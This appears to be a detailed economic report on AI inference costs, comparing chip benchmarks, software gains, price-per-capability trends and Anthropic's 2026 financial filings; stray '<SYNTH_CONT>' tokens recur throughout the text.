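| 50 | 982 | $0.34 |
| 75 | 647 | $0.52 |
| 100 | 249 | $1.36 |

Giving each user 50 tokens per second costs three times as much per token as running the same chip at its peak, and 100 tokens per second costs 12 times as much. The token counts include prompt tokens. With eight prompt tokens for every generated token, 34 cents per million tokens is about $3.10 per million generated tokens. The newest run is from May 20, 2026, so the figures exclude any later software improvements.

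In August 2026 SemiAnalysis added AgentX, the coding-agent test mentioned earlier. It replays 393 of the firm's own Claude Code sessions, replacing the content but keeping the timing and the pattern of repeated text (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026, *AgentX*). On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 prompt tokens and 413 answer tokens, and a tenth of prompts were longer than 272,000 tokens. The fixed-length test mainly measures the chip and its kernels, while AgentX also measures how well the server stores and moves caches and sends each request to a machine that holds the right one.

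Results from the two tests can't be compared directly. vLLM reports up to 130,000 tokens per second per chip on AgentX. That is 44 times the H200's peak in the table, largely because nearly all of those tokens are prompt tokens read from the cache.

### Why peak arithmetic misleads

The H100 and H200 perform the same number of operations per second. Yet SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports that, at 50 tokens per second per user, the H100 produced only 74 tokens per second on DeepSeek R1, while the H200 produced 982. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, too little for R1's 671 gigabytes of weights, so the model must be split across several servers connected by a slower network. The H200 has 141 gigabytes per chip, so one server is enough.

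That thirteenfold gap exaggerates the benefit of the extra memory. The SemiAnalysis comparison cited earlier put the H100 at 59 cents per million tokens at 54 tokens per second, while this one puts it at $4.38 at 50 tokens per second. The two must have used different setups, perhaps one with speculative decoding and one without. At peak throughput, the H200 is 2.2 times as productive as the H100, which is probably a better guide to the benefit of the extra memory.

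To address the weakness of arithmetic ratings, Epoch AI has introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*).

Extra memory can increase the room for caches more than proportionally, because the weights take up the same space on any chip. Nvidia's B300 has 50% more memory than the B200. Quilici and colleagues found that a server running DeepSeek V4 Pro had room for about 43 million tokens of context with eight B300s, and 22 million with eight B200s. This is roughly what we would expect if the weights take up 850 gigabytes, which leaves about 690 gigabytes free on the B200s and 1,450 on the B300s. But the cost per token was similar, because the B300 costs more per hour.

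The B300 also comes in a version called the GB300, and comparing the two shows how much faster links between chips can save. Fast links join eight B300s in a server but 72 GB300s in a rack. Each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second over these links, but only about 100 between servers. The hourly prices are almost equal, at $2.26 and $2.31. On DeepSeek R1 at 167 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis puts the cost per million tokens at 37 cents on the B300 and 14 cents on the GB300. At 240 tokens per second, the two cost about the same because the batches are too small to fill even the slower links. On DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens per second, the GB300 costs more, at $2.10 against $1.41 for the B300, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*.

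Electricity is a small part of the hourly price, but a site's power supply limits how many chips it can hold. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, put a B200's power draw at 2.17 kilowatts, including cooling and other overhead, so ten megawatts can power about 4,600 of them. An operator that can't get more power may reasonably prefer the chip that produces the most tokens per megawatt, even if another is slightly cheaper per token.

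The estimated cost also depends on which hourly chip price is used. SemiAnalysis estimates that an H200 costs $1.22 an hour to own at large scale, $1.59 to rent from a specialist cloud company and $2.05 at retail. At 50 tokens per second, the cost is 34 cents with the lowest of these prices and 58 cents with the highest.

### From Hopper to Blackwell racks

The H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300 to the next one, Blackwell. For DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX, SemiAnalysis finds that the GB300's cost per million tokens rises from 0.8 cents at 103 tokens per second per user, the figure cited earlier, to 2.9 cents at 168 and 11 cents at 234. SemiAnalysis has no H200 results at any of these speeds. Quilici and colleagues found that the H200 was competitive with the B200 on cost when it served only a few sessions. With many sessions, it ran out of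 memory for caches, and fetching them from the server's main memory made users wait too long. Nvidia claims that the GB300 is up to 10 times cheaper per token than the H200 on AgentX. The independent results support a large advantage for busy services but don't confirm that number.

On the older DeepSeek R1, Patel and colleagues found that Blackwell racks produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as H100s at 40 tokens per second per user, and 65 times as many at 116. The gain at 116 is so large mainly because the H100 was near its top speed, where very few users can share it. An operator that needs only 40 tokens per second per user can expect a gain much closer to 9.7 times.

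Such comparisons often change more than the chip. In March 2026, Nvidia advertised a 35-fold cost advantage over Hopper for its new system. AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026) pointed out that the new system used 4-bit numbers and speculative decoding, while Hopper used 8-bit numbers. AMD sells a competing chip, but number formats do explain much of the gain in some tests. On the model GLM-5, the B200 delivered up to 3.65 times as many tokens per dollar as the H200, a Hopper chip. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* attributes a factor of about 1.2 to the new chip generation and a factor of 2.4 to 3.0 to the 4-bit version of the model. Hopper can't calculate in 4 bits, so buyers of the newer chip do get that saving, but only if the 4-bit model is good enough for their users.

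Older chips also get less attention from programmers. Hopper performs badly on Kimi K3 partly because nobody has written kernels tuned for that combination, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*.

Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, widens the gap again. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) reported in July that engineering samples of a Rubin rack gave five times the performance per dollar of a GB200 rack on DeepSeek R1. Nvidia's own headline figure is up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB300 rack, on AgentX at 160 tokens per second per user. The two figures differ in model, baseline, speed and unit, so they can't be used to check each other.

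### TPUs and chips built for decoding

Google's Ironwood TPU competes mainly on price. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) published the chip's first independent results in September, using Qwen3.5 397B in 8 bits. At 20 tokens per second per user, Ironwood produced 9,364 tokens per second per chip, only 5% more than the B200's 8,903. But it delivered 50% more tokens per dollar, which implies an hourly price about 30% lower. At 100 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost 18 cents on Ironwood, 22 on the B200 and 28 on the B300.

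Despite its advantage, Ironwood took longer to start responding at the busiest setting, where users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first token, compared with 3.8 on the B200. Ironwood doesn't support 4-bit arithmetic, so Nvidia's chips still lead for 4-bit models. Ironwood's public software also couldn't yet make good use of separate chips for prefill and decode. Google pays an estimated $1.03 per chip-hour, less than outside buyers pay.

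Amazon's Trainium3 may be even cheaper for coding agents. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Trainium3 delivered up to 2.28 times as much work per dollar as the GB300 on AgentX in late November, but Amazon submitted the results and they are still a preview.

Chips built for decoding change the expensive, high-speed end of the curve. They keep the weights in on-chip memory, which is far faster than the memory beside a GPU but holds much less. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, a Cerebras CS-3 reads 21,000 terabytes per second, compared with 8 for a B200, but has only 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. The weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro would fill about 20 CS-3s. Peddie's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* reports that Groq 3 LPX, a 256-processor system that Nvidia plans to pair with Rubin racks, generated more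 than 3,400 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, a small model, in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. This result doesn't show the cost per token.

GPUs can also go faster than they usually do. Eight B200s could in theory read the active 4-bit weights of GLM-5 about 3,000 times per second, but the fastest ordinary result in SemiAnalysis's 8,000-token test was 181 tokens per second for one user. Starting and synchronizing kernels takes most of the time. TileRT, a program that compiles the whole decode stage into a single kernel, reached 340 tokens per second on eight B200s. It serves one request at a time, so the cost per token is high, but an operator can return the GPUs to ordinary work when demand for fast answers drops, which specialized chips don't allow.

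### What software alone has gained

Repeated runs of one model on one chip are the cleanest measure of progress in serving, because the hardware and the model's ability stay the same. Shan and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on the B200 with vLLM at 50 tokens per second per user. They measured about 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt at the model's release in late April 2026 and nearly 500,000 on June 5. The chip's power allowance didn't change, so software alone raised throughput by a factor of about 1.7 and cut the cost per token by 40% in six weeks.

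The table lists this alongside results from Patel and colleagues for DeepSeek R1, from PyTorch for the GB300, and from Google for its own TPU.

| Chip and model | Period | Throughput multiplied by | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200, DeepSeek R1 | October 2025 to February 2026 | 1.0 | None |
| B200, DeepSeek R1 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Up to 2 | None reported |
| B200, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April to June 2026 | 1.7 | None reported |
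| GB300, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April to June 2026 | 5 | Speculative decoding added |
| Ironwood, Qwen3.5 397B | April to June 2026 | 3.1 (mostly decode), 4.7 (mostly prefill) | None reported |
| AMD MI355X, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 days from release | Over 100 | 8-bit weights replaced by 4-bit |

The gain was a hundredfold mainly because performance started so low. On the first day, each user of the MI355X received one or two tokens per second because much of the model ran on slow general-purpose code.

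Gains are largest in the first weeks after a new model or chip arrives, and they can stop once the software is mature, as they did on the H200. An operator that froze its software in a model's first week could be paying several times more than necessary by the summer, while one running an old model on an old chip may gain nothing from updating. These results are for public software. A large AI company with its own engineers may start with more efficient software and improve less.

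### Measured throughput as a share of the ceiling

The formulas for pass time give an upper limit on throughput that can be compared with a measurement. One example is DeepSeek R1 on a server with eight H200s, without speculative decoding, handling requests with 8,000 prompt tokens and 1,000 answer tokens. At the rated speed, prefill takes 0.30 seconds of one chip's time per request, excluding the arithmetic for attention. The server has about 457 gigabytes free for caches, enough for some 770 requests at once, and each pass takes 29 milliseconds to read its entire memory. Generating the answers takes a thousand passes, or 0.31 seconds of one chip's time per request. Each chip could therefore handle 9,000 tokens in 0.61 seconds, or about 14,900 per second. The measured peak of 2,965 tokens per second per chip is 20% of that limit.

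If each user is promised 50 tokens per second, a pass can last at most 20 milliseconds. This limit reduces the batch to about 160 requests and the ceiling to 7,000 tokens per second, so the measured 982 tokens per second is 14% of the ceiling. Comparing 982 with the higher ceiling would give 7%, but would count the throughput given up to meet the promised speed as waste.

Finn's estimate of 20–50%, cited earlier, comes from InferenceMAX results for the simpler Llama 70B. Finn's company, Doubleword, sells slower batch processing at a discount and benefits from the view that real-time services leave chips underused. Patel and colleagues say the H200's results stayed flat because it was close to its theoretical peak from the start. That is hard to reconcile with 20%, unless their peak already allows for communication and other delays. Even a perfect program couldn't recover the whole gap, because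 some of those delays are built into the hardware.

### Why production costs more than a benchmark

A benchmark sends requests in a steady stream, so the chips always have work. It also reports the best setup at each speed, chosen from 161 setups for the H200 running DeepSeek R1, while an operator has to choose a few and keep them as traffic changes. Some of the setups with the best results also make users wait a long time for the first token. AgentX reduces one source of inflated results by mostly using the standard software that customers can download, rather than versions tuned for the test.

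Patel and colleagues used their results to estimate the margins of Crusoe, a cloud company that sold DeepSeek R1 for $1.35 per million input tokens and $5.40 per million output tokens. They put its costs at no more than $0.23 and $2.96, for gross margins of up to 83% and 45%. These estimates leave out downtime and idle capacity. If Crusoe's chips were in use only half the time, a million output tokens would cost it $5.91, more than the price it charged.

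The benchmark can also overstate input costs for a service whose customers often repeat their prompts, because its fixed-length runs use random text with prompt caching switched off. For a service with little repetition, the H200's 34 cents per million tokens is a best case. The same million tokens would cost $1.16 if the chips were rented at retail prices and busy half the time.

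## Measuring progress by the price of a fixed capability

The largest change customers see is that new cheap models can do what only expensive ones could before, and benchmarks that hold the model and chip fixed don't measure it. To measure this change, researchers choose a benchmark score, find the cheapest model that had reached it by each date, and fit a trend to the prices. METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI models, calls the quantity "expenditure at fixed score" and notes that it is finite only for models that can reach the score. The method therefore can't put a price on an ability no model has yet.

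### A price trend built from six models

In 2025, Epoch AI applied the method to six benchmarks. One of them, GPQA Diamond, is a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-4 scored 33% on it, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The table lists each model that matched that score at a new low price.

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
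| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of these prices gives a 40-fold fall per year, the rate Epoch AI reports. The fall is 27-fold per year if calculated from only the first and last prices. Nearly all of the decline came in the first 14 months, and the price dropped by one cent over the next seven months.

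Depending on the benchmark and milestone, the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. The lowest figure is for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. The highest is for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, and it is based on only four models released within seven months. The price fell about 60-fold across those models, which is equivalent to 900-fold over a full year. Without the last of them, Phi 4, the annual rate from first to last would be about 29-fold. Phi 4 is also the final point in nine of Epoch AI's 21 trends, so an unusual price or score for it would distort many of them. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest falls are recent and may not persist.

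Earlier, in November 2024, the investment firm a16z had estimated that the price of reaching either of two fixed scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was falling by a factor of 10 a year.

### Counting the tokens a task needs

Both of those estimates use the price per token, which can mislead when models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The total cost fell by a factor of about three in those eight months, even though the price per token must have nearly tripled.

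Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore priced complete benchmark runs. They took the number of tokens each model used from Epoch AI's records and multiplied it by the lowest price any provider was offering at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025, and for GPQA Diamond they have 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted

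**log(cost of the run) = a + b × log(score ÷ (1 − score)) + c × time**

The b term accounts for better models costing more, and c gives the yearly change in cost at a given score. The main results exclude any model that an earlier model beat on both score and cost.

On GPQA Diamond, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5. On a mock version of AIME, a mathematics competition, the factor was 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs to fix, it was 4.7, but the 13 data points are also compatible with a modest price increase. These figures come from the March 2026 revision of the paper, which first appeared in November 2025. The paper summarizes them as a 5- to 10-fold fall per year.

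Newer data show a somewhat faster fall. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the cost per question at a fixed score fell by a factor of 13 a year on five benchmarks. The factor was 7 to 10 for games such as chess and 16 to 19 for mathematics. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), dates the trend from 2023. Roodman also searches across reasoning settings and token budgets, which allows more ways to find a low price than Gundlach and colleagues had.

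One of the examples shows how much those settings matter. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. At Luna's launch price of $6 per million output tokens, $0.0004 buys fewer than 70 output tokens. Unless the calculation uses a later, lower price, Luna must have written hardly any reasoning, so much of the saving probably came from shorter answers.

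Costs have fallen even faster on coding tasks, though these trends are less reliable. WeirdML is a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. GPT-4's June 2023 score cost about 60 cents per problem at first, and by 2025 the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B could match it for about 0.14 cents. Across all scores, the cost halved roughly every two months, falling by a factor of about 65 a year.

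That factor depends heavily on how the line is fitted. An ordinary regression, which attributes all the scatter to prices, gives a factor of 33 a year, while a regression that attributes it to release dates gives 146. For Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises with a shorter price history, the same two methods give 31 and more than 3,000.

### New abilities get cheaper fastest

The age of a capability explains much of the disagreement. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given score falls by a factor of 75 a year when a model first reaches it, but by a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. If the initial rate held for those two years, the cost would fall 5,600-fold. If the quarterly decline instead slows steadily from the first rate to the second, the cost falls about 350-fold.

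Gundlach and colleagues find the same pattern across score levels. The cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell by a factor of only 1.7. A study that tracks GPT-3.5's abilities will therefore report a very different rate from one that tracks last year's best model, even if both are done well.

Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level of capability can charge a premium until rivals catch up. Suppose a model costs $2 per million tokens to serve and sells for $10. A rival then offers an equally good model, which costs the same to serve, for $2.50. The price of that capability has fallen by a factor of four without any improvement in efficiency. Such a fall can happen only once, because the rival's price is already close to its serving cost.

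It is also hard to tell when a cheaper model has matched an expensive one. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, the flagship that OpenAI had released eleven weeks earlier at five times the price per token. Luna won on 9 of 23 benchmarks and lost on 14. It did well on agent and professional tasks, but on a test of recall from long documents it scored 41.3% against GPT-5.5's 81.5%. The token price therefore fell 80% in eleven weeks for customers who need only agent and professional work, but not for those who search long contracts for details, because they could not have switched to Luna.

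### Prices across the whole market

Tracking the cheapest model that reaches a given score leaves out most of what customers buy. Economists face a similar problem with computers, which improve while their sticker prices stay much the same, so they estimate how price depends on quality. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) applies this method to language models by combining 4,605 benchmark scores into one capability measure, joining it to 21,024 list prices, and estimating how much the price of a given level of capability changed each month.

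From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or by a factor of 1.7 a year. Half of the total change came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap new models entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, and it ends before most of that year's large price cuts.

Zhu finds that the list prices of models already on sale fell by only 7% a year, so a customer who never switched models saved little.

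Averaging explains only part of the gap between a factor of 1.7 and the factors of 5 to 13. Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above the January 2025 median of capability, and it fell by a factor of 1.6 a year. Among models above the 75th percentile, the factor was 2.3. The period must matter too, since Zhu measured these falls from January 2025, after the sharp fall of early 2024. The choice of models also matters. In a subset of 56 models with usage records from one marketplace in 2025, the fall was a factor of 7 a year, or about 21 when Zhu weighted models by the tokens customers used.

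Zhu could not establish whether the price per completed task fell, because the token counts all came from the summer of 2026. Applying them to earlier months hides any change in how many tokens a given model generated. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) groups models by price instead of capability, using 62 price records from 2020 to 2026. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models, which cost less than 50 cents per million input tokens, and every 1.55 years for mid-range models. For flagships, priced above $5, the estimated halving time is 3.59 years, but the fitted curve explains only 3% of the variation, so there is hardly any trend.

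These declines are slow partly because of how the models are sorted. A flagship whose price drops to $2 counts as mid-range from then on, which removes the drop from the flagship trend. The tiers are also inconsistent, because Du lists GPT-4 as a flagship but starts the mid-range example with GPT-4 at $30. The study shows that companies keep launching expensive models, but it provides little evidence about the price of any particular ability.

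### Models trained on the test

A model that has seen a benchmark's questions in training can score higher than its capability warrants. The method of tracking the cheapest model is especially vulnerable, because one small model with an inflated score can set a new low price. a16z acknowledged in 2024 that developers could train models on MMLU, deliberately or by accident.

Zhu tested how much this could matter on nine of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models in the capability measure. The tenth had too little data. On six of the nine, models with the same overall capability scored differently depending on their release year. Contamination would produce that pattern, but other differences between models from different years might too.

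Removing the six suspect benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but under one method of correcting for measurement error, it reduced the estimated annual price decline from 53% to 30%. The estimate depends on how much better each model is than the last, and the suspect benchmarks had changed those gaps. Agreement on how models rank is therefore weak evidence that an estimated price trend is right.

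Gundlach and colleagues offer a related reason for caution. When they included every model, the annual factor fell from 5.3 to 3.8 on GPQA Diamond and from 11.7 to 7.0 on AIME. They think models that look inefficient on one benchmark may have been built for other goals, such as faster answers. The same reasoning implies that models set records partly because their strengths happen to suit the benchmark.

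### Separating hardware, competition and algorithms

A falling price can reflect cheaper chips, thinner margins or better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues separate the three in two steps.

They first look only at open-weight models, where competition between hosts should keep prices close to the cost of serving. If prices for all models fall faster than prices for open ones, the difference roughly measures shrinking margins. They then remove the effect of cheaper hardware, using an estimate that the cost of a given amount of chip performance falls 30% a year, and count the remaining price decline as algorithmic progress.

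| Step | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Annual fall in cost, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Annual fall in cost, open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Implied effect of competition (first row ÷ second) | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Effect of cheaper hardware (1 ÷ 0.7) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithmic progress (second row × 0.7) | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The first factor in each column is the product of the last three, apart from rounding. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 70% of the fall in price on GPQA Diamond but only about half on AIME, where competition had a much larger effect. Estimated algorithmic progress is slightly more than threefold a year on both benchmarks.

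The number is less certain than the agreement suggests. The 90% intervals are 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA Diamond and 1.4 to 7.9 for AIME. The result also depends on using only models that set a new record for score or cost. With every open-weight model included, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of 1.2 a year before the hardware adjustment, and the interval includes the possibility that the cost rose.

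The hardware adjustment multiplies by 0.7, but the source the paper cites for it is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year". A 30% improvement in performance per dollar lowers cost by 23%, so the adjustment should divide by 1.3 instead. That would put algorithmic progress at 3.5 on GPQA Diamond, a small change compared with the interval.

The other problem, which could matter more, is that new chips can improve tokens per dollar much faster than 30% a year, as the earlier comparison of Blackwell racks with H100s showed. If companies that host open models gained that much by upgrading, part of what the paper attributes to algorithms came from hardware.

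Du's split is harder to use. It attributes 103.7% of the fall in cost to a residual and −0.9% to GPU hardware. The residual includes everything the calculation didn't measure, including shrinking margins, because the data are prices. Du interprets it as software and architectural innovation.

Forecasters have already adopted the lower estimate despite its uncertainty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the factor of 3.22 a year but acknowledges that this figure comes from two benchmarks and a few open models over a short period.

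### Why algorithmic progress is more than better serving

The factor of three is the yearly gain from algorithmic progress, which the paper defines broadly to include better training data, distillation and mixtures of experts as well as better batching, caching and kernels. In the earlier formula for the cost of a task, this progress includes using fewer tokens, doing less work per token and getting more useful work out of each chip.

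In the table of GPT-4-level models, the cheapest way to match GPT-4 changed from GPT-4 itself in March 2023 to Phi 4, a far smaller model, in December 2024. A company still serving GPT-4 would have gained nothing from Phi 4 unless it switched.

An earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues suggests that better models account for much of the progress. It compared models released at different times using prices collected in 2025, mostly in May, so old and new models ran on that year's chips and serving software. An improvement in serving, such as a better way of filling batches, would lower the prices of both and largely cancel out of the comparison. Still, for each year later that an open-weight model was released, the price at a given score was lower by a factor of roughly 3 to 12, depending on the method. Some of this difference could arise because hosts have little reason to tune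 software for old models, but most of it probably reflects newer models doing the same work with less computation.

That analysis also divides the trend into two parts, the number of active weights needed for a given score and the price per weight. Distillation and mixtures of experts reduce the number of active weights, while the KV cache and speculative decoding reduce the price per weight. Among high-quality models, the price per weight fell relatively little.

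Even a threefold gain each year would therefore be a poor guide to how much an operator could save with the model it already serves. For example, if serving software alone improved by a factor of 1.5 a year on a fixed model and chip, the remaining factor of 2 would come from better models and shorter answers.

### The newest models cost more to run

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated the cost of running whichever model held the record on each benchmark. That cost rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even though older capabilities became cheaper and the price per token generally fell.

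Record-setting models use much more computation. If a unit of computation becomes 10 times cheaper but the new record takes 100 times as many units, reaching it costs 10 times as much as reaching the old one did. In an extreme case in December 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

The evidence for the exact rate is thin because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark, but a separate regression with more data supports the general point. On GPQA Diamond, the odds of a correct answer from models on the cost frontier rose 3.7-fold a year. With the cost of the run held constant, they rose 2.0-fold a year, so roughly half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending. The effect was smaller for mathematics and programming, which the paper suggests may have gained more from reinforcement learning.

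A company that automated a task in 2024 could have cut its bill every year by switching to cheaper models that did the task equally well. If it had instead always moved to the strongest model available, it would probably have paid more for each task.

### Choosing a measure for a forecast

The table gives each measure as an annual factor. Unless marked as a rise, it is a fall.

| Measure | Annual factor | Useful for estimating | Leaves open |
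|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token price at a fixed score (Epoch AI, 2025) | 9 to 900 | How soon an existing ability becomes available at a low list price | The cost of a task, if the cheaper model writes more |
| Lowest cost of a benchmark run or question at a fixed score (Gundlach and colleagues; Roodman and Bye) | 5 to 13 | When a task that models can already do becomes affordable | How much of the fall comes from thinner margins, and the price of abilities no model has yet |
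| Average token price at constant capability (Zhu) | 1.4 to 2.4 | How list prices move across the market | Discounts, tokens per task and serving cost |
| Token price of an unchanged model (Zhu) | 1.07 | The bill of a customer who never switches | The operator's cost, which can fall while the price stays the same |
| Token price within a price tier (Du) | 1.2 to 1.9 | What companies charge for economy and premium models | What those models can do |
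| Cost at a fixed score for open-weight models, adjusted for hardware (Gundlach and colleagues) | About 3 | The combined pace of better models and better serving software | What an operator could save with its present model and chips |
| Cost of running the best model available (Gundlach and colleagues) | Rise of 3 to 18 | The budget of a customer who always wants the best score | The cost of repeating last year's work |

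## What operators' accounts and price cuts reveal about cost

Price trends alone don't show whether serving costs fell or profit margins shrank. Operators know their own costs but rarely publish them, and usually give investors only a single percentage. More evidence appeared in 2026 because Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares, and because Anthropic and OpenAI both cut prices sharply within a few months.

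### Efficiency figures from Google and Microsoft

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors on the *Q4 earnings call* that the company had lowered "Gemini serving unit costs by 78% over 2025". Something that cost $1 to serve at the start of the year would have cost 22 cents at the end, about 4.5 times less. Pichai credited model changes, greater efficiency and better utilisation, but didn't say how much each contributed.

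He also didn't say whether the figure is per token or per request. Only a per-request figure would count shorter answers as a saving.

The figure may also be an average over everything Google serves. If half of all tokens came from a large model that costs $1 per million and half from a small one that costs 10 cents, the average would be 55 cents. If the small model's share then rose to 90%, the average would drop to 19 cents, although neither model had become cheaper to run. Google also released new models during the year, so the 78% does not measure its saving on any one model.

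Google's August 2025 study of energy use put the energy for the median text prompt in the Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours. That includes the AI chips, their host computers, idle machines and data center overhead such as cooling, but not training. The figure had fallen by a factor of 33 in 12 months. The study attributed a factor of 23 to changes in the models and only 1.4 to keeping machines busier.

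Energy use roughly follows chip time, so the median prompt must have become much cheaper to serve, but the average prompt may not have. If a growing minority of users ask for long reports, those requests can take up most of the chips' time without changing the median.

In July 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that software alone had raised the number of tokens per GPU by 90% in a year for OpenAI's GPT-4o family of models. That cuts the cost per token by 47% if the price per chip stays constant. Of the three figures, this is the most relevant to what an operator can save with its present model and chips, because it excludes new hardware and most of the effect of new models.

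### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, on October 26, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, or 55% of its $16.286 billion in revenue.

That bill includes research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, says less than a third of the bill went to serving customers. That would be under $3 billion, or at most 18 cents per dollar of revenue. The total comes from the company's accounts, but the serving share is an estimate.

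For 2025, Epoch AI's breakdown had put serving at $2.7 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, or 60 cents per dollar. It derived the $2.7 billion from a 40% gross margin reported by the news site The Information. If both estimates are right, the serving cost per dollar of revenue fell by a factor of at least 3.3 in about a year. How much of that was a lower cost per token depends on what happened to prices, since

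**serving cost ÷ revenue = cost per token ÷ average revenue per token**

Anthropic's cost per token fell by about 70% if its average revenue per token stayed the same, by 85% if that revenue halved, and by 54% if it rose by half. The actual fall can't be calculated from the prospectus, which, as Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, reports neither the number of tokens processed nor the revenue and cost per token. The prospectus also omits how much of the contracted computing capacity is in use.

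Some of the change may also come from differing definitions. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the company doesn't disclose what it pays them. A gross margin would normally subtract such payments, but Downing's estimate covers only compute costs.

The quarterly figures don't depend on how anyone divides costs between serving and research. The table combines results from the amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, with a ratio for late 2025 from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Some entries are calculated by subtraction.

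| Quarter | Revenue | All compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | about $3.0 billion | $0.67–0.69 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute tripled between the end of 2025 and the second quarter, but that doesn't show that tokens became three times cheaper to produce. According to Strauss and O'Reilly, the company contracts for most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its compute bill can't rise as quickly as demand. When sales more than double in a quarter, it may be using the same chips more fully or shifting chips from research to serving.

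The drop in the third quarter is an equally poor guide to efficiency. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute costs rose from 48% to 58% of revenue, and that about half of them, $5.0 billion, came under short-term commitments. The amended filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), describes this capacity as costing "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts.

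Price cuts also raised compute's share of revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Adding that back would lower the compute share from 58% to 56%. If Anthropic bought no short-term compute in the second quarter, a premium of about 40% on that compute would explain the rest of the increase. So its engineers could have reduced the chip time needed for every token while the company's cost per token rose.

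Later accounts will be harder to compare with these. Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a cloud service and record the expense as capacity became available. It now increasingly leases equipment directly, including $161 billion in five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that accountants treat such leases more like investments. This accounting difference alone could change reported profit.

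### Reported margins

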